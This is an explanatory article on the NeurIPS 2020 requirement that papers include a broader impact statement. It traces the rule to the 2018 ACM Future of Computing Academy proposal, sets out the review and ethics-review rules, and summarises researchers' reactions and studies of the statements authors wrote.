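# The NeurIPS 2020 broader impact statement and the ACM proposal behind it

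## Where did the idea of a compulsory impact section come from?

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) required every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the work's ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Authors had to cover both good and bad outcomes, though those with very theoretical papers could write that the discussion did not apply.

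The idea came from outside the conference. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) referred people who wanted guidance to a proposal published two years earlier by Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and eleven co-authors. They had asked for a stricter requirement than NeurIPS adopted.

### Conferences, reviewers and grants

NeurIPS is an annual meeting for research on machine learning and computational neuroscience. Its general chair in 2020, Hugo Larochelle (2020), reported over 20,000 registrations that year, up from roughly 13,000 the year before. In most sciences, researchers give a talk at a conference and publish later in a journal. Computer scientists treat a paper in the proceedings of a selective conference as the finished publication, and it counts as one in hiring and promotion. Whoever sets the submission rules of a big conference therefore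 has a good deal of power over how researchers in the field write their papers.

Program chairs hold that power for one year at a time. Below them, area chairs oversee reviewing, and reviewers, who are researchers in the field, read the submissions and assess their quality. Under NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), neither reviewers nor area chairs could see who had written a paper, and all authors had to be available to review if asked. Reviewing was already under strain. The Computing Community Consortium, or CCC (2020), reported large increases in submissions at many computing conferences.

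Some conferences had already asked reviewers to consider ethics. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes several networking conferences that require approval from an institutional review board (the committee that vets research on human subjects) and reserve the right to judge a paper's ethics for themselves. Those checks cover harm done during a study to the people whose data it uses, but not harm from what others might later build with the results.

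Grant applicants already knew the phrase "broader impacts". Since 1997, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, has judged proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". NSF's guidance, *Broader Impacts*, phrases the second criterion as the question "How does your research benefit society?", and all the outcomes it lists as examples are benefits. The statute behind the criterion, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, lists seven goals, including economic competitiveness, national defense and public health, and does not mention harm. Applicants can mention downsides, but Prunkl and colleagues point out that this kind of wording gives them little reason to.

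Scientists never fully agreed on what the criterion was for. Some liked being made to think about the effects of their work, while others found it confusing or burdensome. The confusion has lasted. The National Science Board (2025), which governs NSF, published what Seger (2026) calls the first review of the criteria since 2011. Of the NSF staff who answered its survey, 96% found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% found it clear how to assess broader impacts. The board recommended renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits", which would make it explicit that the criterion covers only benefits.

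### The ACM Future of Computing Academy

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society of about 100,000 members that publishes journals and runs conferences. In early 2017 its president, Vicki Hanson, announced in the society's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, a self-governing Future of Computing Academy (FCA) for younger professionals. Members would typically be in their twenties or early thirties when they applied. The first class had 46 members, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Sun Young Park selected for prestigious ACM initiative* (2017).

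At the academy's first meeting, in June 2017, many members agreed that computing researchers had to do more about the harms of their inventions. After some months of discussion, Hecht and his co-authors published a blog post on 29 March 2018, and the same text is available as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). The blog post appeared in a series called "FCA Discussions", whose posts, the authors noted, "do not consist of final, formal recommendations". The proposal was never ACM policy, and no conference had to follow it.

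The academy lasted about four years. Moshe Vardi, a senior editor of the society's magazine, reported in *An Association of the Members, by the Members, for the Members* that the ACM Council had dissolved it effective September 2021. He blamed a leadership that called for change and then let it fizzle out, though he admitted that people gave him conflicting explanations. Vardi was not a neutral observer, since Hecht's group had thanked him for contributing to their discussions and ACM's leaders had met his own recommendations on social responsibility with what he called "a thundering silence".

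### What the post proposed

Hecht and colleagues began by complaining that computer scientists' papers, grant applications and press releases advertise the good a technology will do and leave out the harm. For example, researchers who automate part of somebody's job write about relief from "time-consuming" tasks. Those who study crowdsourcing, where companies give small tasks to workers online, write about lower costs and tend not to mention that the pay can fall below the minimum wage. Hecht and colleagues compared this to a medical profession that reported the benefits of its treatments and ignored the side effects.

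The ACM proposal asked reviewers to use a power they already had, by insisting that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors were already writing about the positive impacts, so in practice this meant insisting on the negative ones. Any reviewer could apply the rule without waiting for a committee and cite the post as justification. The post suggested discussing these impacts in a section near the end of a paper, like "Limitations" or "Future Work".

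How much the proposal requires depends on the meaning of "reasonable". As a starting point, the proposal offered a lenient test, under which a paper should address a relevant harm if that harm had already received significant media coverage. Subfields could write more formal guidelines later. The test is easy to apply because authors and reviewers can both look up the coverage. But it leaves out harms that journalists have not yet noticed, which a technical author may know more about than the public does. Prunkl and colleagues argue that AI researchers are well placed to foresee applications of their work and its technical risks. Authors who did only what the media test required would contribute little of that knowledge.

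Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to expect evidence for any harm a paper mentioned, with citations to research inside and outside computing and to articles in reputable media. They also wanted reviewers to stop tolerating "hand-waving" about benefits. They advised authors to list technologies and policies that could reduce the harm, even when the work looked beneficial without them. They hoped this would lead computer scientists to support such policies publicly and make research on reducing harms more rewarding.

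The post argues that some research does more harm than good, at least when considered in isolation. Researchers with such a project should first describe the further research or policy that would make its benefits outweigh its harms. If they still cannot make a reasonable case, the post treats grant proposals and papers differently. Reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal, because taxpayers have no reason to pay for research that will hurt them. Conferences should still publish a paper, but the profession should judge its members on their choice of projects, so that someone who kept choosing harmful ones would struggle to get a job or tenure, much as a plagiarist does. For an individual researcher, that is arguably a worse prospect than a rejected paper, and the post does not say who would judge researchers or how.

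Reviewers could still reject a paper for misrepresenting its impacts. One example in the post is a conference paper that predicts illness from people's behavior on social media. Hecht and colleagues expected reviewers to reject it if it described earlier diagnosis but omitted privacy, security and discrimination. The paper could be accepted once it discussed those risks rigorously, and it was advisable but optional to argue that it did more good than harm.

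The ACM proposal would have made an argument for net benefit compulsory for grant applications. Its example is a team seeking public money to develop robots that look after older adults and people with disabilities at home. Under the norms of 2018, the team would write that the robots will make care cheaper and free workers from "repetitive" tasks, but would leave out the possible job losses in a sector that employed over one million people in the United States. Some of those workers would be funding, through their taxes, research that threatens their own income. Under the proposed rule, reviewers would reject the application.

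To succeed, the team would have to discuss the job losses rigorously, then either argue convincingly that the project already does more good than harm or say what additional work would make that true. The proposal does not include a successful version, but a nearby example gives some idea of one. It concerns technology that lets disabled people do alone what once took a paid helper. The losses include the helper's wages and companionship, and the inventor might suggest tools for remote social support as a partial remedy.

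Grant review also has the advantage of timing, which the post does not dwell on. The authors expected their rule to push researchers towards building better technology, and a grant reviewer can still influence what gets built. Prunkl and colleagues observe that the research is finished by the time a paper reaches a conference. Requiring an impact section at that stage can change only the write-up and perhaps the next project.

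### Four objections and how well the replies hold up

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that researchers make such predictions all the time. Researchers who promise social good in a grant application are already forecasting the effects of their work, and the rule only requires them to forecast the harms too. This is a strong reply to anyone who advertises benefits, but a weaker one to a mathematician who proves a theorem without claiming any.

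They added that many harms are foreseeable in any case, and that the threat of driverless vehicles to jobs had been obvious for years. This claim is easier to make about harms that were already in the news by 2018. Prunkl and colleagues cite a less encouraging experiment by Owen and Goldberg, in which a British funding council asked nanoscience researchers to submit a register of risks, including environmental and societal ones, with their applications. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future societal impacts. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Researchers may well be able to foresee more than they usually write down, but in this experiment simply asking them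 to do so was not enough.

Authors and reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a harm, or how to weigh it against a benefit. For papers, the proposal said they need not agree, because the author only has to list the impacts. That removes much of the problem, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the discussion is "rigorous" enough. For grants, where somebody must weigh harms against benefits, the proposal recommended a "big tent" reading until there were better standards. This asks reviewers to be lenient without explaining how to compare cheaper care with lost jobs.

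By then there was some evidence of what happens when reviewers must rule on ethics without shared standards. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM received a paper on internet censorship whose authors had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites they could reach. After long debates, the program committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that peer oversight can suffer when the community has not agreed on its norms.

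A third worry was that reviewing would be unfair while norms were forming, because some papers would be penalized for omissions that reviewers overlooked in others. Hecht and colleagues accepted this, saying that the harm was minimal compared with the benefits and that they expected some of their own papers to be affected. They didn't estimate the size of the harm or the benefits. Their advice that individual reviewers start at once would make the unfairness worse, since a paper's acceptance could depend on whether its reviewer had read their blog post. NeurIPS instead announced a rule in advance for the whole conference, which largely avoids this problem.

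Finally, they foresaw boilerplate, standard wording that authors reuse from paper to paper. They discouraged it but thought that even boilerplate would be an improvement, since papers almost never mentioned harm. This is the weakest of the four replies. It is hard to reconcile with their demand for rigor, and it assumes that an empty statement does no harm. Prunkl and colleagues warn that such statements could falsely reassure readers and lead researchers to see ethics as a formality. Until 2020, nobody could measure how much boilerplate authors would write.

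### Reactions in 2018 and 2019

The post started an argument that summer. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) described a long, combative thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where one commenter wrote, "Engineers are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role." Some academics had doubts too. In *Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform*, Williams and Gilbert (2019) sympathized with the hope for more ethical research but were skeptical about the means.

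Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student who worked on following a person from one camera feed to another, told Axios that bad actors can always misuse new technology and that researchers "cannot control them". He was probably right, but the proposal mostly called for disclosure, not control. Axios described two uses of his research in one sentence, a government tracking its citizens and a mother finding her lost child at an amusement park. A reviewer following Hecht's rule would have wanted a similar statement, with evidence.

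Others thought the profession was overdue for a change. Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at OpenAI, called researchers' reluctance to engage with the ethics of their work "frankly shocking". In a speech that July, Hecht warned his colleagues that they could end up like people in the oil and tobacco industries, telling their grandchildren they had just been doing their jobs.

Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, had already written in a paper about his computer-vision algorithm that researchers have a duty to consider the harm their work might do. He told Axios that he added the statement after a member of the military came up to him at a conference, excited about using the algorithm to analyze drone footage.

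## What did NeurIPS require in 2020, and could a paper be rejected over it?

From 2020, everyone who submitted a paper to NeurIPS had to write a broader impact statement, as Redmon had done voluntarily. VentureBeat (2020) reported the new rule on 24 February, the week after the organizers published it alongside the call for papers. The call carries the names of Larochelle, the general chair, and the four program chairs: Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato.

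The organizers explained the requirement in a Medium post, which Prunkl and colleagues quote. They wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the benefits, because machine learning had a growing effect on society. Their shorter explanation in the call for papers was that a paper should offer "a balanced perspective".

NeurIPS did not explain what the broader impact section was supposed to achieve. Prunkl and colleagues list several possible aims, including getting researchers to reflect, anticipating impacts and identifying unethical research. These aims call for different kinds of reviewing. A thoughtful forecast that turns out wrong can still show that researchers reflected, but catching unethical research requires authors to be candid about their own work and reviewers to have some power to act on what they read. Michael Littman,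 the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that the norms were "not yet well established" and that he expected them to take form over the next several conferences.

### The instructions to authors

Authors had three official documents to consult: the call, a style file and a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ). The call listed the statement fifth among eight changes. The chairs set no minimum length and did not ask for citations. At the 2019 conference, organizers had suggested that authors might have to report their models' carbon footprint, but the 2020 chairs did not explicitly require this. Littman pointed out that many papers are conceptual and need no large-scale computing.

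NeurIPS (2020) required authors to use its style file, a template for the typesetting system LaTeX. The template's broader impact section had four prompts: who might benefit from the research, whom it might disadvantage, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method takes advantage of biases in the data.

One later paper, *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022), uses the four prompts as headings. It describes a label that warns people about problems in a dataset before they use it. Under disadvantage, the paper notes that the label is in English, so people who don't know the language may not benefit. Under failure, it mentions that someone might use a future version to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known issues. The paper had to put deliberate misuse under failure because none of the prompts covers it, even though "nefarious uses" were among the organizers' reasons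 for having the section.

In the FAQ, NeurIPS let authors put the section on extra pages before the references, outside the eight-page limit, so they did not have to cut results to make room for it. NeurIPS exempted very theoretical work and work so general that its authors foresaw no particular application. The second exemption is odd because a method too general to have one obvious application may end up with many, which Prunkl and colleagues give as a reason why the impacts of machine learning are so hard to foresee.

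The template was even looser, allowing authors who believed the section was not applicable to them to "simply state this" (quoted in *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021). An author who had read only the template could reasonably have concluded that they were free to decide for themselves whether to opt out, even for an applied paper.

The FAQ also supplied sentences to copy. A theoretical paper with no foreseeable impact could include the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For other papers, it provided an outline with blanks for a positive impact, a negative consequence and its cause, and a caution about what might happen if the system failed.

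Authors also received conflicting information about whether reviewers would see the section, and so whether they could mark it down. In February, VentureBeat reported, citing Littman, that statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, to avoid revealing authors' identities. But in its FAQ, NeurIPS told authors to include the section in the submission for review. The chairs may have changed their plan, or someone may have confused the statement with the funding disclosure, which did appear only in final versions.

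### Guidance from outside the conference

For "additional motivation and general guidance", the FAQ linked to two texts by Hecht and one from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based in Oxford. It also gave one example of a finished discussion.

Hecht followed his 2018 proposal with a blog post of suggestions for NeurIPS 2020 authors, many of whom would also be reviewing that year. He told them it was not a reviewer's job to judge a submission for its impacts, though he thought the conference's leaders should probably address the question directly.

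The third text was *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, by Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues, who described it as unofficial. It used an "impact stack" to place a piece of research among the layers of work that lead to an application. This was most useful to people working far from any product, who might otherwise have opted out. Ashurst and colleagues hoped that the exercise would, over time, improve the field's expertise in governing technology. Five of the guide's seven authors also co-wrote the six-author article by Prunkl and colleagues, which lists a lack of guidance among the requirement's problems.

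The example was a paper by Gillick and colleagues. According to Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, its ethics statement was 191 words long. Authors had little other guidance on how much to write.

### Two questions on the review form

NeurIPS said in its FAQ that it would not reject a submission solely because of its broader impact section, but that reviewers would check whether the section was adequate. In the call for papers, it warned that it might reject a paper for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Assessing the section and rejecting a paper on ethical grounds were separate mechanisms, each with its own question on the review form.

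Question 11 on the review form, reproduced in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), was whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work. Reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially. The guidelines did not specify any consequence for a "no". Reviewers also gave each paper an overall score, which was supposed to reflect its contributions.

In Question 12, reviewers had to say whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns. The examples were methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias" or that have harm or injury as a primary purpose. Reviewers who answered yes had to explain why, but could not let the concern affect their score. If the area chair agreed with them, the paper could go to a second group of reviewers with expertise in ethics and machine learning.

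A mathematically strong paper on optimization might include only two lazy sentences about its impact. A reviewer could answer "no" to both questions, and NeurIPS could still accept the paper. Another paper might present a system for ranking job applicants, built from data that put women at a disadvantage, and discuss the problem frankly and at length. A reviewer might answer "yes" to both questions, and NeurIPS could reject that paper despite its excellent statement.

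Reviewers could not reject a good paper just because its impact section was poor, but the word "solely" left it unclear whether they could count a poor section against a borderline paper. The guidelines told reviewers to keep question 12 out of the score but gave no such instruction for question 11.

Authors had good reason to confuse the two mechanisms. Both were new and used the word "ethical", and the two questions were next to each other. The statement had to cover the work's ethical aspects and possible uses, and NeurIPS could also reject a paper over either. An author might therefore worry that describing a harmful application would prompt a reviewer to flag it. Nothing in the rules protected authors against this, so it was safer to mention only mild or familiar harms. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a small survey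 in which almost 90% of those who had submitted papers thought it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate.

Researchers who study these statements have disagreed about the rule too. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write that a paper "could not be rejected solely on ethical grounds in 2020" and that this became possible in 2021. Their account of 2020 conflicts with the call and with the program chairs' report that they rejected papers because of ethical considerations. Liu and colleagues probably applied the FAQ's promise about the broader impact section to ethical concerns in general. Abuhamad, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had described the promise correctly two years earlier in her paper with Rheault.

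### The ethics review

*The Ethics Board* (2021), an entry on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes the program chairs' description of the ethics review from their post about the 2020 reviewing process. The chairs appointed one ethics adviser and invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in areas such as AI policy and fairness. The adviser and reviewers read only papers that a technical reviewer had flagged and that had also received strong technical reviews, since NeurIPS would reject the other flagged papers anyway.

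Thirteen papers met both conditions, roughly one in 700 of the over 9,000 submissions. The chairs rejected four of them because of ethical considerations and accepted seven conditionally, which meant that an area chair would check the final version before the acceptance took effect. They presumably accepted the other two without conditions, but did not say so. These figures don't show how many flagged papers had already failed on technical grounds, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers saw an ethical problem.

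Some of the seven had to remove problematic datasets or otherwise change the research they presented. Others had to revise their broader impact section thoroughly and discuss risks and ways to reduce them more clearly. An inadequate section could not by itself get a paper rejected, but once a reviewer had flagged the paper for another reason, rewriting the section could become a condition of acceptance.

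In February, Littman had told VentureBeat that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers, which sounds like a veto. The chairs described a more collective process, in which the original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs all took part in the assessment before the chairs rejected the four papers. A flag went further only if the area chair shared the concern, but NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), the instructions written for area chairs, don't mention the ethics review. Area chairs had to learn about it from the reviewers' guidelines, which NeurIPS also asked them to read.

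The chairs considered the review a success and praised the quality of the assessments. Outsiders could not check this for the four rejected papers, because NeurIPS had promised to publish reviews only for accepted ones. *The Ethics Board* was written by someone who had once proposed an ethics board for theoretical computer science, mainly to deal with plagiarism and disputes over credit. It accepts that the four rejections could have had legitimate reasons, such as biased data, but warns of "a fine line" between those and rejecting a paper because one dislikes its results. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell which had happened in the four cases.

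### How the rules compared with the 2018 proposal

NeurIPS shared its basic idea with Hecht and colleagues, but the details differ a good deal.

| | ACM proposal, 2018 | NeurIPS rules, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the rule | Individual reviewers, who can start at once | The conference, through its review form |
| Evidence for claimed impacts | Citations to research and reputable media | No stated standard |
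| Ways to reduce harm | Recommended for every paper | Not among the template's prompts |
| Inadequate discussion of impacts | Reviewers can reject the paper | Not sufficient reason to reject the paper |
| Harmful research, honestly described | Publish it, but judge the researcher's choice of projects | Possible rejection after ethics review |
| Boilerplate | Discouraged, but better than silence | Sample sentences supplied |

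The NeurIPS rules differed most from Hecht's proposal in what could get a paper rejected. Gibney (2018), in *The ethics of computer science*, wrote that Hecht wanted researchers to disclose negative consequences "or risk rejection". Under his proposal, an author could publish harmful work by being open about the harm. NeurIPS promised not to reject papers for poor disclosure alone, but it reserved the right to reject some kinds of harmful research however well the authors disclosed the harm. The comparison isn't exact, because Hecht and colleagues were concerned with research that does more harm than good overall, while NeurIPS's two examples were unfair bias and work whose primary purpose is harm.

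NeurIPS also asked for much less evidence. The only standard it gave reviewers was the word "adequately", and the outline in its FAQ had no place for citations. The sample sentences reassured anxious authors about the expected format, but they made matters worse by giving everyone the same wording to start from, which leads to boilerplate. If NeurIPS wanted specific statements, it would have done better to offer several good examples from different subfields.

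Hecht and colleagues also proposed that technology journalists act as a second set of gatekeepers, which no conference could bring about. Journalists would ask researchers and companies about the downsides of their inventions, and call other experts if they heard only good news. This would have covered products and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), which NeurIPS's reviewers could not control.

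### How much did the proposal influence NeurIPS?

The organizers recommended the proposal in the FAQ as "motivation" as well as guidance, so they presumably agreed with at least some of its argument. But they didn't link to it in the call for papers, and their recommendation doesn't show that it was the main cause of the rule.

Growing concern about harmful research, some of which NeurIPS itself had published, also led to the statement and the ethical screening, according to *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the abstract for a workshop at that year's conference. Deborah Raji, one of the workshop's organizers and then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, had told VentureBeat in February that the new rules might be a response to questionable papers from the previous year. She mentioned an algorithm that generated comments and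 could spread misinformation on social media. Liu and colleagues note that NeurIPS had already hosted workshops on the ethics and governance of AI every year since 2018.

The ethics review is the clearest sign of influences other than the ACM proposal, since Hecht and colleagues did not propose a separate panel of ethics experts. The networking conferences that judged papers' ethics themselves were a closer precedent.

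## How did authors react, and what did they write?

The argument began on Twitter within days of the announcement. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, suggested that the statements might help authors realize "whether their work is worth submitting". Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, challenged her to name a case where someone should hold back a paper because of its broader impact. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), Redmon replied with his own example, writing that he had given up computer vision research, though he enjoyed it, because of its military uses and the threat to privacy.

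Grosse thought that predicting AI's effects on society was a job for specialists, not for people who write technical papers. VentureBeat quoted his complaint that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Redmon answered that leaving the work to other people because it is hard was "a really bad argument". Raji agreed with Grosse about the lack of training ("In my education, we weren't really given a vocabulary around any of this"), but she told VentureBeat that researchers should think about the uses of their work while they are still doing it, because companies turn AI research into products so quickly.

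Prunkl and colleagues give Grosse's worry some support. They write that people might think it inappropriate to ask ethicists for a statement on whether a computer can feasibly implement a concept such as fairness, and asking computer scientists to assess social consequences is the same request in reverse. Still, a lack of expertise is a better reason for authors to get help than to write nothing.

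Some supporters expected little from the statements themselves. Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things", according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. In a LessWrong comment on Ofer's *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), Gordon Seidoh Worley predicted that at worst some papers would gain "extra fluff sections". He still considered the rule a small win, much as Hecht and colleagues had preferred boilerplate to saying nothing.

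### Theory, politics and unclear rules

Theorists complained instead that they were being asked to speculate. Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, made a version of this complaint in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020). He wrote that a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on the social good and evil of an "obscure technical advance". He overstated the rule, since researchers could usually have written that the discussion did not apply to such a paper.

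Domingos also argued that a learning algorithm can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) that if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. This reply answers Domingos, but it also helps explain the theorists' frustration, because the harm depends partly on what somebody later puts in for x, and the inventor of a general method often doesn't know what that will be.

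Domingos objected mainly to the ethics review. In December 2020 he tweeted that it was "alarming" for NeurIPS to reject papers on that basis, and asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias. GeekWire reported the quarrel that followed. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that qualitative methods are rigorous too, and that people like Domingos lacked the humility to admit they didn't have those skills. Domingos's former department objected to his tone and to his dismissal of concerns about harm. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called considering the ethics of AI research "absolutely essential" but thought Domingos had a point about online attacks.

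Domingos's question about bias was fair, since outsiders had no way to check the four rejections. But he doesn't name any paper in his op-ed that reviewers rejected for political reasons. The quarrel soon shifted to the conference's name change and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, so it is weak evidence of what most authors thought of the statement.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2020), who did not publish at NeurIPS, read the official documents as an outsider in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*. She also worried that a candid statement could get a paper flagged because its author had "handed over the matches that started the fire". Authors who knew more about a danger than their reviewers would be slightly safer keeping quiet, even though that knowledge is the main reason to ask them.

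Hullman also heard mixed messages about the purpose of the statements. The organizers mostly presented reflection as valuable in itself, but some speakers at the conference seemed to want statements that would help others judge which technologies to pursue. Advocates kept calling the requirement an experiment, which she thought was honest but unlikely to build trust among researchers who wanted to know what it would lead to.

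### A survey of 50 researchers

Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, tried to find out how widespread such views were. They circulated an anonymous online survey through email lists, Slack channels and social media, and analyzed the first 50 responses. Thirty-seven of the respondents (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS, and the others answered a separate set of questions.

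The vast majority of the 37 respondents spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone outside their team of co-authors. Almost half said it was not challenging. More than 75% believed that NeurIPS had not considered the statements at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Even so, 43% were confident or very confident that their own statement was adequate.

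In written comments, one respondent called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." A third expected statements to become pro forma, because authors could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". Others did not feel qualified to write a statement. Some supporters thought the reflection was the most valuable part of writing one.

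When asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, 56% of respondents said no and 44% said yes. Someone who said no could still support a requirement, such as a narrower question about ethics. Respondents agreed much more about what would have helped. Examples were the most popular request, at 92%, followed by guidelines.

The close results are very weak evidence because so few people responded. The 56% amounts to 28 people against 22. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, too wide to determine which side had the majority. This sample wasn't random, since people chose whether to answer, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond. Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general, and they warn that the sample may be too small for firm conclusions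 about whether outside help improved a paper's chances. Only about six of the submitters had sought such help.

The lopsided results are more useful. If most authors had understood how the statements would be assessed, only a very odd sample would have had 90% of respondents confused about it, and the official documents were in fact unclear. The survey also shows that some authors had each complaint, but not how common each was among the people behind over 9,000 submissions.

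### How much did authors write?

The statements themselves are better evidence, because NeurIPS published one with every accepted paper. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 of them. The median length was 138 words, but a few long statements raised the mean to 169, about seven sentences.

About 10% of papers opted out. To find them, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was a real attempt, then labeled the 361 shorter ones by hand. They counted 185 as opt-outs. The shortest read only "Not applicable", but others were harder to classify. Some authors wrote that the discussion did not apply and then mentioned a real-world application, and one statement said that the method "brings risk" without specifying the risk.

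Ashurst and colleagues marked 74 statements as ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The opt-out rate would have been about 7% if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements and about 11% if they had counted all 74, so it doesn't depend much on these judgments. However, the count would have missed a refusal longer than 60 words.

The differences between subject areas were much larger:

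| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All accepted papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something, even though the FAQ had described this as unnecessary for very theoretical work. Location mattered less to whether authors opted out, but statements averaged 182 words in papers with only US affiliations and 135 in a group of 97 papers with Chinese affiliations. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ between the two countries, but also mention that writing in English may simply be more work for some authors.

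Hullman quotes separate figures that the program chairs published for all submissions, including rejected ones. About 9% had no broader impact section, and most had one of about 100 words. The 9% is separate from the 10% opt-out rate, which counts accepted papers that had the section but used it to decline to discuss the subject. The chairs rejected no paper for leaving the section out, but they required it in final versions. Some authors may have left it out because they had read in February that only final versions would include it.

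The two sets of figures also don't show that better papers had longer statements. Authors whose papers were accepted had time to expand their statements after submission, and the chairs gave 100 words as a rough description of a histogram.

### What did they write about?

To measure tone, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative", excluding negated ones. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". They also contained an average of 1.3 synonyms for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation".

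They acknowledge that this is a crude proxy. An author who writes that a method could be used in hospitals probably means this as good news, but the sentence counts as positive only if it includes a word like "beneficial". Machine learning researchers also use "positive" and "negative" as technical terms unrelated to tone, as in "false positive". Anyone who filled in the blanks in the FAQ's outline would have used both words, however little they had to say. Authors seem to have leaned towards benefits, but we can't tell from these counts by how much.

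Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes. They looked at how authors described consequences (such as how specific and how certain they were), which areas of life they mentioned, and what they recommended doing about the harms. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its results) each came up in 10%, and labor in 6%.

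The last figure is striking because job loss was one of Hecht and colleagues' main examples, and newspapers had covered automation for years. Authors seem to have written most readily about problems their own field already studied, such as bias, robustness, privacy and interpretability, where they had their own methods, and papers to cite.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that authors avoided the subject in several ways. Some did not mention negative consequences, some declared there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Some discussed the effect on their technical field but not on society.

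*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) gives examples of subtler evasions from 35 preprints of accepted papers. Some authors blamed any possible harm on malicious users or careless engineers. Others treated wider adoption of their method as a benefit in itself, or wrote what amounted to a sales pitch. One paper acknowledged that its method might fail and confuse engineers, but said that this would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Another said that the benefits of foundational research far outweighed risks "lying further downstream".

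Boyarskaya and colleagues also found good practice. One statement warned that a technique could cost crowdworkers their income from labeling data, and another discussed how a safeguard might fail. They praise Hu and colleagues for considering effects on researchers, engineers and society, but criticize them for making harm depend on users' motives. Boyarskaya and colleagues did not report how common each habit was, and could not have established that from 35 preprints that happened to be online before a workshop deadline. Some authors may also have revised their statements before publication.

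The statements varied widely in length and detail. For theoretical work, some authors used the FAQ's nine-word sentence saying that there was no foreseeable consequence. This gives readers the author's conclusion but doesn't show how much thought went into it. At the other extreme, the statement in the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

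The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, including Jack Clark, who had complained in 2018 about researchers' reluctance to discuss ethics. Some of the 31 contributed mainly by analyzing ethical issues. The paper's broader impact statement shows what the format allowed, but few other teams could have assigned people to this work.

### Why were so many statements thin?

Many papers may have had little foreseeable impact. That would explain a good part of the opt-outs, since theory and optimization made up 17% of accepted papers but, by the rates above, about 43% of opt-outs. It explains the short statements less well. Statements in the 96 computer vision papers averaged 166 words, slightly below the conference mean, although Redmon had left the field because of its surveillance and military uses.

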